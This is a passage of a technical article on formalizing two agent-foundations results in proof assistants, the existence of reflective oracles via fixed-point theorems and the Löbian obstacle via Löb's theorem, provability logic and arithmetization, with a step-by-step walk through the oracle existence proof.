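# What a machine-checked proof of reflective-oracle existence and of the Löbian obstacle needs: fixed-point theorems, Löb's theorem, provability logic and arithmetization

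## The two results and what it means to formalize them

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that uses mathematics and logic to study idealized reasoning agents. Two of its results concern self-reference. The first is that there is an oracle, an idealized black box that a program can consult, which answers correctly about programs that consult that same oracle. The second is that an agent that acts only on formal proofs cannot, by the obvious argument, prove that a successor with the same design is safe to build. Both results came out of work around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, between 2013 and 2015.

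Formalizing a result means writing its definitions and proof in a language that a computer program can check step by step. The arguments specific to these two results are short, but the mathematics they depend on is longer. The existence of reflective oracles depends on a fixed-point theorem from topology, and the Löbian obstacle depends on a theorem by the logician Martin Löb about what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. A machine can check the two results only after this background mathematics has been formalized too.

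### Reflective oracles

Matching Pennies is a game in which two players each pick heads or tails. The first player wins if the picks match, the second if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) ask what happens when both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power that have each other's source code and can predict each other perfectly. No outcome is consistent. If the first program plays heads, the second foresees it and plays tails, but then the first foresees that and plays tails too, and so on without end. If each program tries to predict the other by simply running it, both loop forever. A halting oracle, which tells whether an ordinary program ever stops, doesn't help either, because the opponent is now a program with an oracle, which the halting oracle doesn't cover.

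The same trouble arises with a single program M that asks a predictor what M will return and then returns the opposite. Any answer the predictor gives is wrong. This is the liar paradox written as a program, and it shows that no deterministic predictor can be right about every program.

Fallenstein and his co-authors let the predictor answer at random, though only in borderline cases. Their programs can flip coins and can call an oracle O. A call to O consists of a program M and a rational number p between 0 and 1, and the question is whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. They call O reflective if it meets two conditions:

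- if M returns 1 with probability greater than p, then O answers 1 (yes) with certainty;
- if M returns 1 with probability less than p, then O answers 0 (no) with certainty.

When the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and O may randomize between its answers with any probabilities. The theorem is that a reflective oracle exists.

The liar program shows how the randomness helps. Suppose M calls O on the pair (M, 1/2) and returns the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that O answers 1, so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, M would return 1 more than half the time, so O would have to answer 1 with certainty, contradicting q < 1/2. Similarly, if q were above 1/2, O would have to answer 0 with certainty, which is also a contradiction. If q = 1/2, M returns 1 exactly half the time, and O is then allowed to answer 1 with any probability,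 including 1/2.

For one program, this takes only basic arithmetic. The theorem requires a single oracle that is correct about infinitely many programs at once, many of which refer to one another, and proving that such an oracle exists requires a fixed-point theorem.

A fixed point of a function f is a point x with f(x) = x. For f(x) = 1 − x on the interval from 0 to 1, the fixed point is x = 1/2.

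A correspondence is a function whose values are sets of points, and a fixed point of a correspondence F is a point x such that x ∈ F(x). The liar program gives the correspondence with F(q) = {1} when q < 1/2, F(q) = {0} when q > 1/2, and F(1/2) = [0, 1], so its only fixed point is q = 1/2.

The values are sets because an ordinary function that jumps may have no fixed point. For example, a function on [0, 1] that drops from 1 to 0 at the midpoint has none unless its value there is 1/2. If its value there is instead the whole interval [0, 1], the midpoint is a fixed point. Fallenstein and colleagues obtain their oracle as a fixed point of a single set-valued correspondence, on a space with one coordinate for each pair of program and threshold and another for each program.

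The result matters to game theory because agents that use such an oracle to choose their best action against each other end up in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of such a game arises from some reflective oracle. The general theorem gives no procedure for computing the oracle, although the paper does give one for certain finite sets of questions. Anyone formalizing the theorem has to choose between two versions. The conditions above concern programs that halt with probability 1 and return 0 or 1, while the proof in the paper's appendix covers a stronger version that also constrains the answers about programs that may run forever.

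### The Löbian obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a default action, which might be to do nothing, and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a formal proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The proof must be in a fixed theory T, a set of axioms and rules such as Peano arithmetic (PA) or the set theory ZFC. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the default. Anyone who believes that T proves only truths can see that this agent never does worse, in expectation, than its default.

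Suppose now that the suggestion is a rewrite that replaces the suggesting component with a better one and keeps the proof-checking rule. To approve it, the agent needs a proof in T that the successor will do at least as well as the default. The natural argument is the one from the last paragraph, that the successor acts only on what it has proved in T, and what T proves is true. A human outside the system can believe that what T proves is true, but the agent has to prove it inside T, and no consistent theory of the relevant strength can prove this about itself. This is the Löbian obstacle. The post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives a rough version of it, that mathematical systems can prove the soundness only of weaker systems.

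The agent cannot avoid the general claim by checking the successor's decisions one at a time, at least when the successor is smarter, which is the case Fallenstein and Soares care about most. In a later paper, whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they argue that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor abstractly. In the same abstract they concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on formal proofs, but defend the proof-based setting as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

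Löb's theorem makes the obstacle exact. It uses the notation □φ, read "box φ", for "T proves φ". T can express this in its own language because formulas and proofs can be coded as numbers, which makes "some number codes a proof of φ" a statement of arithmetic. So □(0 = 1) means that T proves 0 = 1, and its negation, ¬□(0 = 1), expresses in T that T is consistent.

The trust that the agent wants has the form □φ → φ, "if T proves φ, then φ", where φ is the claim that the successor's action is good enough. Löb's theorem is:

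If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Löb proved his theorem while answering a question Leon Henkin had posed in 1952 about sentences that are provably equivalent to their own provability. Löb showed that any such sentence is provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out that, oddly, although all theorems of PA are true of the natural numbers, PA can prove □φ → φ only in the trivial case where it already proves φ. When φ is 0 = 1, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, since □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to the consistency of the theory T, and if T proves it, T also proves 0 = 1.

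The agent can have the trust it wants only about claims it could prove without any trust. In the setting of Fallenstein and Soares, T would have to prove that every action open to the successor is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make that default the worst policy. Adding the missing trust to T as an axiom does not help, because if the axiom covers everything the enlarged theory proves, the enlarged theory is inconsistent.

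Strictly, the obstacle is the failure of one natural proof. A machine can check the theorem behind this failure, that no consistent T of sufficient strength proves □φ → φ for every φ. The theorem doesn't settle whether a quite different argument could justify the rewrite.

### Where the results came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), which MIRI's publications page still lists as a draft. A tiling agent approves the construction of successors that share its decision criterion, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) included reasoning about smarter successors as one of four topics under highly reliable agents. The reflective-oracle paper followed in 2015, first as a technical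 report and then in abridged form at a logic conference.

MIRI's researchers had some experience with proof assistants, the software that checks formal proofs. MIRI's publications page lists a 2015 paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on reflection in HOL, the higher-order logic that several of these programs use. In a reply to outside reviewers, hosted by Open Philanthropy, MIRI described a follow-on project under Kumar as "slow going" because of rough edges in HOL. MIRI persisted partly because formalizing an idea for reflection helps to vet it.

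### Proof assistants, kernels and libraries

In a proof assistant, a person writes definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and the program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The relevant proof assistants here are Lean, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq), Agda, HOL Light and HOL4. Much of each program is there for convenience, including search procedures that fill in routine steps. The correctness of accepted proofs depends on the kernel, a small core that checks every inference. If a search procedure has a bug and produces a bad proof, the kernel rejects it. A person still has to compare the definition of "reflective oracle" in the file with the one in the paper, because the kernel cannot check that they match.

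A library is a maintained body of checked definitions and theorems that later work can import. Lean has Mathlib, and Isabelle has the Archive of Formal Proofs in addition to the libraries it ships with. A formalizer with a good library can start from real analysis or topology instead of the axioms.

Formalizing Löb's theorem requires distinguishing the proof assistant's own logic from T, the theory the theorem is about. A Lean proof of 2 + 2 = 4 establishes a fact about numbers, whereas a Lean proof of "PA proves the formula 2 + 2 = 4" establishes that the formula, which is a piece of data, has a derivation in PA. In the second case, PA is the object theory, the theory being studied, and Lean's logic is the metatheory, the theory used to study it.

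The formalization must keep proofs in Lean separate from the agent's proofs in T. Lean's logic is stronger than PA, so one can prove in Lean that every theorem of PA is true of the natural numbers. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, which restricts what PA can prove about itself. If a formalization used Lean's proof of PA's soundness where it needed the agent's own proof in T, the obstacle would not appear, and Lean's kernel would report no error.

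### The price of a missing theorem

The existence proof in *Reflective Oracles* takes about a page. The paper defines the correspondence, checks a few properties, and gets the fixed point in one sentence by invoking an infinite-dimensional generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, with a reference to a 1952 article by Ky Fan. In a proof assistant, that step takes one line if the library has the theorem. Otherwise, the formalizer has to prove it. A standard route starts with Brouwer's theorem that every continuous map from a closed ball to itself has a fixed point, extends this to correspondences in finitely many dimensions, and then passes to infinitely many by an approximation argument. Each stage needs definitions and lemmas that have nothing to do with oracles. Together they take more work than the page about oracles, so it is worth checking early whether a weaker theorem would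 be enough.

The work of proving Löb's theorem is uneven in the same way. The proof takes only a few lines of propositional reasoning, given a self-referential sentence and three basic properties of □. Proving those properties for an actual theory such as PA takes far longer, because it requires describing a proof checker in the language of arithmetic and then proving, partly inside arithmetic, that the description behaves correctly.

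Five ingredients account for most of the work of formalizing the two results. The oracle theorem and the obstacle share almost none of them, so two teams could work in parallel.

- A fixed-point theorem for correspondences, strong enough to deliver the oracle.
- A machine model, meaning an exact definition of programs that flip coins and call an oracle, together with the probability that such a program returns 1. The paper deals with the definition in a sentence.
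- Löb's theorem itself, derived from the three properties of □ and the diagonal lemma, which supplies the self-referential sentence.
- GL, or Gödel-Löb logic, a modal logic that treats □ as a bare symbol and takes □(□A → A) → □A as an axiom. It captures a good deal of reasoning about provability without any coding of proofs.
- Arithmetization, the coding of formulas and proofs as numbers, which turns □ from a bare symbol into an actual formula of T.

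## The reflective-oracle existence proof, step by step

Fallenstein and colleagues state the existence of reflective oracles as Theorem 2.1 of their paper and prove it in Appendix B. The proof turns the requirements on the oracle into many conditions, each about a single step of a single machine, and then uses a fixed-point theorem to satisfy them all at once. The rest of the proof is elementary, though a few steps need more care in a proof assistant than on paper.

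### The exact statement

Write P_O(M = 1) for the probability that machine M returns 1 when it runs with oracle O. In symbols, the two reflection conditions are:

- P_O(M = 1) > p ⟹ P(O(M, p) = 1) = 1
- P_O(M = 1) < p ⟹ P(O(M, p) = 0) = 1

Different calls to the oracle are independent random events, even when they repeat the same query. The probabilities P(O(M, p) = 1), one for each pair (M, p), therefore completely specify an oracle.

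A query is a pair (M, p) such that p is a rational number between 0 and 1 and M, run with O, halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1. An oracle is reflective on a set R of queries if the two conditions hold for every pair in R. Theorem 2.1 has two parts:

- (i) There is an oracle that is reflective on the set of all queries.
- (ii) For any oracle O and any set R of queries, there is an oracle O′ that is reflective on R and gives the same answers as O, with the same probabilities, on every pair outside R.

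Part (i) follows from part (ii) by letting R be the set of all queries, but a machine-checked proof must fill a small gap in this step. Whether a pair is a query depends on the oracle, because M may halt with one oracle and run forever with another. Part (ii) mentions two oracles and doesn't specify which one determines the pairs that R may contain.

The stronger version that Appendix B proves offers an easy way out, because its conditions make sense for every machine:

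- P_O′(M = 1) > p ⟹ P(O′(M, p) = 1) = 1
- P_O′(M = 0) > 1 − p ⟹ P(O′(M, p) = 0) = 1

If M is sure to return 0 or 1, these conditions are equivalent to the original ones, since P(M = 0) > 1 − p then means P(M = 1) < p. With the stronger conditions, R can be any set of pairs, and the theorem no longer needs the term "query". It seems best to formalize this version and derive the original as a corollary.

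### The correspondence

The proof looks for two tables at once. The entry query(M, p) is the probability that the new oracle answers 1 on the pair (M, p). The entry eval(M) stands in for the probability that M returns 1. If 𝓜 is the set of machines, a pair (query, eval) is a point of the space

A = [0,1]^(𝓜 × (ℚ ∩ [0,1])) × [0,1]^𝓜,

which is a product of countably many copies of the interval [0, 1].

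The correspondence f sends each point (query, eval) to the set of points (query′, eval′) that meet certain conditions. The conditions on query′ are:

- if (M, p) is in R and eval(M) > p, then query′(M, p) = 1;
- if (M, p) is in R and eval(M) < p, then query′(M, p) = 0;
- if (M, p) is outside R, then query′(M, p) = P(O(M, p) = 1), the old oracle's value.

When (M, p) is in R and eval(M) = p, query′(M, p) can be anything in [0, 1].

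The conditions on eval′ look one step of computation ahead. For this purpose a "machine" includes the current contents of its tapes, so that whatever remains to be done after one step is again a machine. There are four cases for the first step of M:

- M takes a deterministic step and becomes N. Then eval′(M) = eval(N).
- M flips a coin and becomes N with probability r and N′ with probability 1 − r. Then eval′(M) = r · eval(N) + (1 − r) · eval(N′).
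- M halts. Then eval′(M) is 1 if the output is 1 and 0 if the output is 0. For any other output it is arbitrary.
- M calls the oracle on some pair (M′, p′), and becomes N₀ if the answer is 0 and N₁ if the answer is 1. Then eval′(M) = (1 − q) · eval(N₀) + q · eval(N₁), where q = query(M′, p′).

The proof uses eval instead of the true probability that M returns 1 because the true probability can jump as the oracle's answer probabilities vary. Suppose a machine L asks the oracle a fixed question, returns 1 if the answer is 1, and starts over if the answer is 0. Let q be the probability that the answer is 1. Then L returns 1 with probability 1 whenever q > 0, but runs forever when q = 0, so the probability drops to 0 there. At a fixed point, the one-step rule instead gives eval(L) = (1 − q) · eval(L) + q, which forces eval(L) = 1 when q > 0 and allows any value when q = 0. The graph of the allowed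 values against q therefore has a vertical segment at q = 0 in place of the jump, and a fixed-point theorem for correspondences can handle that.

### The liar machine in the equations

The liar program, written M = 1 − O(M, 0.5), has three states. M itself makes the call, N₀ (reached after the answer 0) halts with output 1, and N₁ (reached after the answer 1) halts with output 0. Suppose (M, 0.5) is in R, and write q for query(M, 0.5). At a fixed point the equations are:

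- eval(N₀) = 1 and eval(N₁) = 0
- eval(M) = (1 − q) · 1 + q · 0 = 1 − q
- q = 1 if eval(M) > 0.5, and q = 0 if eval(M) < 0.5

By the same reasoning as before, the only solution is q = eval(M) = 0.5. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) also notes this. Other questions about M have definite answers. If R contains them, query(M, 0.3) = 1 and query(M, 0.7) = 0.

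Applying f repeatedly doesn't find this fixed point, so its existence has to come from a theorem. If we start from q = 0 and eval(M) = 0, with eval(N₀) = 1 and eval(N₁) = 0 throughout, the pair (q, eval(M)) moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and back to (0, 0), and this cycle repeats forever.

### Why a fixed point is a reflective oracle

Suppose (query, eval) is a fixed point, and let O′ be the oracle that answers 1 on (M, p) with probability query(M, p). Let r_T(M) be the probability that M, run with O′, returns 1 within T steps, and z_T(M) the probability that it returns 0 within T steps. The claim is that for every T and every M,

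r_T(M) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − z_T(M).

The proof is by induction on T. For T = 0 nothing has happened yet, so r₀ and z₀ are both 0, and the claim is just that eval(M) lies in [0, 1]. For T + 1, look at the first step of M. If M calls the oracle and gets the answer 1 with probability q, then

r_{T+1}(M) = (1 − q) · r_T(N₀) + q · r_T(N₁) ≤ (1 − q) · eval(N₀) + q · eval(N₁) = eval(M).

The upper bound, the coin flip and the deterministic step work the same way. If M halts, one checks the three kinds of output directly.

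Fallenstein and colleagues bound eval(M) above by the probability that M returns something other than 0 within T steps. Taken literally, this fails at T = 0, where that probability is 0 but eval(M) may be 1. The correct bound is 1 − z_T(M), which also counts runs that have not halted within T steps. The theorem still holds, but a formalizer who copies the paper's wording will be trying to prove a false statement.

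Letting T grow gives

P_O′(M = 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ P_O′(M ≠ 0),

where a run that never halts counts as M ≠ 0. Both reflection conditions now follow for pairs in R. If P_O′(M = 1) > p, then eval(M) > p, so query(M, p) = 1. If P_O′(M = 0) > 1 − p, then eval(M) < p, so query(M, p) = 0. Outside R the oracle O′ agrees with O because the third condition on query′ says so.

### Why there is a fixed point

Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It requires a compact convex space and a correspondence that has a closed graph and non-empty, closed, convex values. The space A has the product topology, in which points converge when each coordinate converges. By Tychonoff's theorem, any product of compact spaces is compact, so A is compact.

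Given (query, eval), each coordinate of (query′, eval′) either has one prescribed value or is free in [0, 1], and no condition links two coordinates of the new point. Each value of f is therefore a product of single points and copies of [0, 1], so it is non-empty, closed and convex. The prescribed values lie in the space because a weighted average of numbers in [0, 1] is also in [0, 1].

To show that f has a closed graph, suppose that (queryₙ, evalₙ) converges to (query, eval), that (query′ₙ, eval′ₙ) converges to (query′, eval′), and that (query′ₙ, eval′ₙ) ∈ f(queryₙ, evalₙ) for every n. The conditions on eval′ are equations between sums and products of finitely many coordinates, so they also hold in the limit. For query′, suppose (M, p) is in R and eval(M) > p. Then evalₙ(M) > p for all large enough n, so query′ₙ(M, p) = 1 for those n, and the limit query′(M, p) is also 1. The case eval(M)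 < p is symmetric, and when eval(M) = p there is nothing to check.

This argument tests closedness with sequences, which is valid in a metrizable space, one whose topology comes from a distance. The space here is metrizable because it has only countably many coordinates. Cole Wyeth raised the issue of metrizability in a comment on Fallenstein's post *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015), and Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) include the check in a more detailed existence proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

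A formalizer can also prove that the graph of f is closed without using sequences. The condition "if eval(M) > p then query′(M, p) = 1" is equivalent to "eval(M) ≤ p or query′(M, p) = 1". Each half of the second form defines a closed set, so their union is closed. The graph of f is an intersection of such unions, one for each condition, so it is closed too. This proof is probably shorter in Lean or Isabelle.

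### What each step needs from a proof assistant

| Step | Mathematics it uses |
|---|---|
| The space A | Product topology, Tychonoff's theorem, convexity of a product of intervals |
| Values of f | Each coordinate is a point or an interval |
| Closed graph | Continuity of coordinates, sums and products |
| Existence of a fixed point | A fixed-point theorem for correspondences |
| Bounds on eval | Probabilities of finite runs, induction on T |
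| Passing to the limit | Convergence of bounded increasing sequences |
| Independent oracle calls | Multiplication of probabilities along a run |

The existence proof can define the probability that M returns 1 without a probability measure on infinite sequences of random events. A textbook treatment would set up such a measure, and prove that the oracle calls are independent, because a run may flip coins and call the oracle without any bound. Instead, one can define r_T(M) by recursion on T, with r₀(M) = 0 and with the four cases of the first step giving r_{T+1} in terms of r_T. The probability that M returns 1 is then, by definition, the limit of r_T(M). The recursion multiplies the probabilities of successive answers, and the argument uses no other form of independence.

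A skeptical reader may want more assurance that these recursively defined numbers are the intended probabilities. A run of T steps has only finitely many outcomes, so it could also be defined using the probability mass functions in Lean's Mathlib, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. A short lemma could then connect the two definitions.

### States instead of Turing machines

Nothing in the proof mentions tapes, heads or alphabets. It uses a set of states and a function that gives the next step from each state. Fallenstein already writes the machines that way in the multibit version, where programs print streams of bits. For the single-bit oracle, a definition in Lean might look like this:

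```lean
inductive Step (S : Type)
  | halt (out : Option Bool)                 -- output 1, 0 or something else
  | next (s : S)                             -- deterministic step
  | flip (r : Set.Icc (0 : ℚ) 1) (s t : S)   -- coin flip with bias r
  | ask  (m : S) (p : ℚ) (s₀ s₁ : S)         -- oracle call on (m, p)
```

A machine model is then a countable type S together with a function from S to Step S. The existence theorem holds for every such model, even if the function isn't computable. Only the argument with sequences needs S to be countable. The liar machine, a model with three states in which state M queries the oracle about M, is a good first test of the definitions.

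Turing machines are an example, because their configurations (the program, the tape contents and the head position) form a countable set and one step of computation supplies the function. Wyeth and colleagues point out that if a machine can read a random bit and halt in the same step, the coin-flip rule has no next machine N to refer to. The definition above avoids this problem by making halting a separate state.

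In Fallenstein's post, the oracle outputs 1 when the threshold is greater than the probability. The later papers use the reverse convention, so a formalizer who works from several of these texts could mix the two up.

### Agents that contain each other's source code

The oracle's uses in game theory need actual programs. Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Let W(a) be a program that simulates what happens if the agent takes action a, and let u be a utility function with values in [0, 1]. Fallenstein and colleagues define a machine E that returns 1 with probability

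(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2.

On average this is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent is the program A = O(E, 1/2). By Theorem 3.1, A takes a utility-maximizing action if and only if O is reflective on the single pair (E, 1/2). The proof requires W to halt with probability 1 whichever action the agent takes.

When there are several agents, each has its own machine Eᵢ, and the simulation inside Eᵢ runs the other agents' programs. By Theorem 4.1, the probabilities sᵢ = P(Aᵢ = 1) form a Nash equilibrium if and only if O is reflective on all pairs (Eᵢ, 1/2).

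In Matching Pennies, for example, let action 1 be heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Player 1 wins with probability s₂ by playing heads and 1 − s₂ by playing tails, so E₁ returns 1 with probability (s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1)/2 = s₂. Player 2 wants the pennies to differ, and the same calculation shows that E₂ returns 1 with probability 1 − s₁. Reflection then requires player 1 to play heads for certain if s₂ > 1/2 and tails for certain if s₂ < 1/2, and player 2 to play tails for certain if s₁ > 1/2 and heads for certain if s₁ < 1/2. The only solution is s₁ = s₂ = 1/2, the game's equilibrium, and the players' randomness comes entirely from the oracle's answers.

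E₁ contains the source code of player 2's program, which contains the code of E₂, which contains the code of player 1's program, which contains the code of E₁. Such programs exist by Kleene's second recursion theorem, which lets a programmer write any program as if it had access to its own source code. Mathlib has this theorem for ordinary partial recursive functions, but the formalizer needs it for programs that also flip coins and call an oracle. The idea of the proof carries over because it only manipulates source code, but the formalizer must first define the richer language and its codes. The formalizer could avoid the theorem by defining a set of states with the circular references built in, as with the liar machine. The result would be correct for those states, but it wouldn't show that real programs can refer to each other in this way.

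Part (ii) of the existence theorem gives the converse, that every Nash equilibrium of such a game comes from some reflective oracle. We start with an oracle whose answers on the pairs (Eᵢ, 1/2) have the equilibrium probabilities, let R be the set of all other pairs, and apply part (ii). The new oracle is reflective on R and keeps the equilibrium answers. For it to be reflective on the pairs (Eᵢ, 1/2) too, the behavior of the Eᵢ must not change when the rest of the oracle changes. This holds if these machines query the oracle only about one another. Wyeth and colleagues state this closure condition, and a formal proof will need it as a hypothesis or a lemma.

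### Oracles that a program can approximate

The fixed-point argument does not show how hard the oracle is to compute. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can print, for each question, an endless list of guesses that converges to the oracle's probability of answering 1, but no one can tell how close the current guess is. They needed this result to study learning in games, where they wanted a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. With a limit-computable oracle, the equilibrium strategies for computable games are also limit-computable.

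The construction lists all the questions as q₁, q₂, and so on, and searches for a reflective oracle through finite approximations. A k-partial oracle assigns each of the first k questions a multiple of 2^−k. A machine run for k steps with such a partial oracle receives each answer with slightly reduced probability and stops without output in the remaining cases, so the resulting output probabilities are underestimates. The partial oracle passes the test at level k if its answers are consistent with these underestimates, which a program can check in finite time. The search moves from level k to level k + 1 by changing each value by at most 2^−(k+1), and it backtracks when no such change passes the test. Since each level has finitely many candidates, the search eventually settles on a sequence whose limit is a reflective oracle.

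This proof still depends on the fixed-point theorem, although Leike and colleagues call it a constructive proof of existence. The search succeeds only if there is an infinite path to find, and they get that path by rounding off a reflective oracle that they already know exists from Theorem 2.1. Wyeth and colleagues do the same. A formalizer who follows either text still has to prove the fixed-point theorem, and then formalize the enumeration and the search.

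The later paper, by Wyeth and colleagues, is the better one to formalize from. Its announcement, *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem*, describes it as mostly spelling out definitions and algorithms that the earlier paper left implicit. The later paper also uses the margin 2^−k throughout, which fixes a mismatch in the 2016 paper. The 2016 paper runs the machine at level k with margin 2^−(k+1), but its proof that the underestimates only improve from level to level uses 2^−k. The lemma fails with the smaller margin, because a value of 1/2 at level 1 may drop to 1/4 at level 2, and the probability of the answer 1 then falls from 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 to 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. Both papers still contain smaller slips. When a partial oracle's value is 0, subtracting the margin gives a negative probability, so the definition should cut it off at 0.

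The two papers also differ over what counts as reflective. When a machine may run forever, the probability that it returns 1 is lower than the probability that it doesn't return 0. Leike and colleagues let the oracle randomize freely for any threshold between the two. The fixed-point proof gives a stricter kind of oracle, with a single cutoff eval(M) below which every answer is 1 and above which every answer is 0. Wyeth and colleagues call these "step" reflective oracles. They need the stricter notion for machines with more than two possible outputs, where the cutoffs for the outputs must add up to 1, and their search includes extra conditions to enforce it.

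Because there is a limit-computable reflective oracle, no program can decide which programs halt when given an arbitrary reflective oracle. If one could, a program could compute the limit-computable oracle's answer about itself to within 1/3 and then do the opposite, without any randomness. Wyeth and colleagues note that some other reflective oracles are not limit-computable.

### What machine-checked work exists

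As of October 2026, there seems to be no published machine-checked proof that reflective oracles exist, although a code repository could contain an unannounced one. Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015) contains no oracle, though its title may suggest otherwise. Their work in HOL4 concerns a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ", which they obtain by assuming a strong axiom of set theory, the existence of a large cardinal.

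The nearest work in game theory is *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), a Lean 4 formalization of games between programs that can read each other's code. It cites Berns's ModalAgents, also in Lean, as the closest earlier project. The agents in both projects reason about what they can prove, so this work is closer to Löb's theorem than to the reflective oracle.

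Forster, Kirst and Mück (2023) developed a theory of oracle computation in Rocq, then called Coq. They define computation with an oracle through functions in Rocq's constructive logic, where every definable function is computable, so they don't have to write out a machine model and their proofs are shorter. Their definitions would need extending for a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs given as data and sometimes answers at random. In Lean, *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) comes with a partial formalization that lists as open work both the standard representation of oracle machines and a version of the limit lemma for computation with an oracle. The limit lemma is the classical theorem that a function is limit-computable exactly when a program with a halting oracle can compute it. Neither gap prevents a proof of the existence theorem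 if the formalizer works with states and a step function.

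## Choosing the weakest fixed-point theorem that suffices

The published existence proof gets its oracle from an infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem, the most general of three classical results that build on one another. Brouwer's theorem, the weakest of the three, suffices if we replace the oracle's jump from "no" to "yes" with a steep slope and then take a limit. A formalizer can therefore skip the topology needed for the two more general theorems, and the existence theorem is no weaker.

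### The three statements

In all three theorems K is a non-empty, compact, convex set. In ℝⁿ, compact just means closed and bounded.

- Brouwer's theorem: if K lies in ℝⁿ, every continuous function f : K → K has a fixed point.
- Kakutani's theorem: if K lies in ℝⁿ, every correspondence F from K to itself with a closed graph and non-empty, convex values has a fixed point.
- The Kakutani-Fan-Glicksberg theorem: the same holds if K lies in a Hausdorff locally convex topological vector space.

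The space in the third theorem is a vector space with a topology in which addition and scaling are continuous, any two distinct points have disjoint neighborhoods, and every neighborhood of 0 contains a convex neighborhood of 0. Any product of copies of ℝ is an example, including the one that contains the space A of pairs (query, eval). Each theorem includes the previous one as a special case, since a continuous function is a correspondence whose values are single points. A closed graph implies that the values of F are closed, so this needs no separate assumption.

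Published statements of these theorems sometimes omit hypotheses, so they need checking before they are formalized. Kiruta's encyclopedia entry *Kakutani theorem* requires K to be compact but omits convexity. Without convexity the theorem is false, since the function that swaps the two points of K = {0, 1} has no fixed point. The version of Fan's theorem that Wyeth and colleagues quote doesn't say that K is non-empty. A human reader assumes this without noticing, but in a proof assistant it has to be an explicit hypothesis.

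### From Brouwer to Kakutani

Wilkins (2016), in *Fixed Point Theorems and Economic Equilibria*, derives Kakutani's theorem by approximating the correspondence F with continuous functions. A continuous map that sends all of ℝⁿ onto K, and leaves the points of K where they are, reduces the problem to the case where K is a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or their analog in n dimensions). The rest of the proof goes as follows:

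1. Cut the simplex into small simplices. At each corner v, pick any point of F(v), and interpolate linearly in between. The result is a continuous function f.
2. By Brouwer's theorem, f has a fixed point z. It lies in some small simplex with corners v₀, …, vₙ, so z is a weighted average of these corners. Because f is linear there, z is also the average, with the same weights, of the chosen points yᵢ ∈ F(vᵢ).
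3. Repeat with finer and finer subdivisions. Along a suitable subsequence, the corners all converge to a single point x, and the weights and the points yᵢ converge too.
4. Since F has a closed graph, the limit of each yᵢ is in F(x). The point x is a weighted average of these limits, and F(x) is convex, so x ∈ F(x).

Subdividing simplices is tedious in a proof assistant, and this step can do without it. Cobzaş (2006), in *Fixed Point Theorems in Locally Convex Spaces*, uses a device due to Schauder instead. Choose finitely many points z₁, …, z_k of K such that every point of K is within ε of at least one of them, and pick yᵢ ∈ F(zᵢ). The approximating function is

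f(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) yᵢ, where wᵢ(x) is proportional to max(ε − |x − zᵢ|, 0) and the weights add up to 1.

Only the zᵢ within ε of x get nonzero weight. The number of points grows as ε shrinks, so Cobzaş can't take the limit weight by weight as Wilkins does. Cobzaş instead shows that the yᵢ with nonzero weight all end up in a small neighborhood of F(x), which also contains their weighted average because it is convex.

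### From finitely many dimensions to infinitely many

The third theorem follows from Kakutani's by a similar approximation. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, starts with a small closed convex neighborhood V of 0. By compactness, there are finitely many points of K such that every point of K differs from one of them by an element of V. Let S be the set of all weighted averages of these finitely many points. S is finite-dimensional, and the correspondence

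F_V(x) = (F(x) + V) ∩ S

maps S to itself and meets Kakutani's conditions. Its fixed point x_V is within V of a point of F(x_V). As V shrinks, the points x_V accumulate somewhere, and the closed graph of F makes any accumulation point a fixed point of F.

The approximating functions that Cobzaş uses also work in infinitely many dimensions. Cobzaş finds their fixed points with the Schauder-Tychonoff theorem, the infinite-dimensional form of Brouwer's, but Brouwer's theorem is enough. All values of f are weighted averages of y₁, …, y_k, which form a finite-dimensional set, so we can apply Brouwer's theorem to f on that set. This proves the third theorem directly from Brouwer's.

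### Route A: the published proof

Fallenstein and colleagues apply the third theorem directly to A. Wyeth and colleagues do the same in a later, more detailed proof. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes the same approach for a related oracle, which answers questions about a predictor that consults the oracle.

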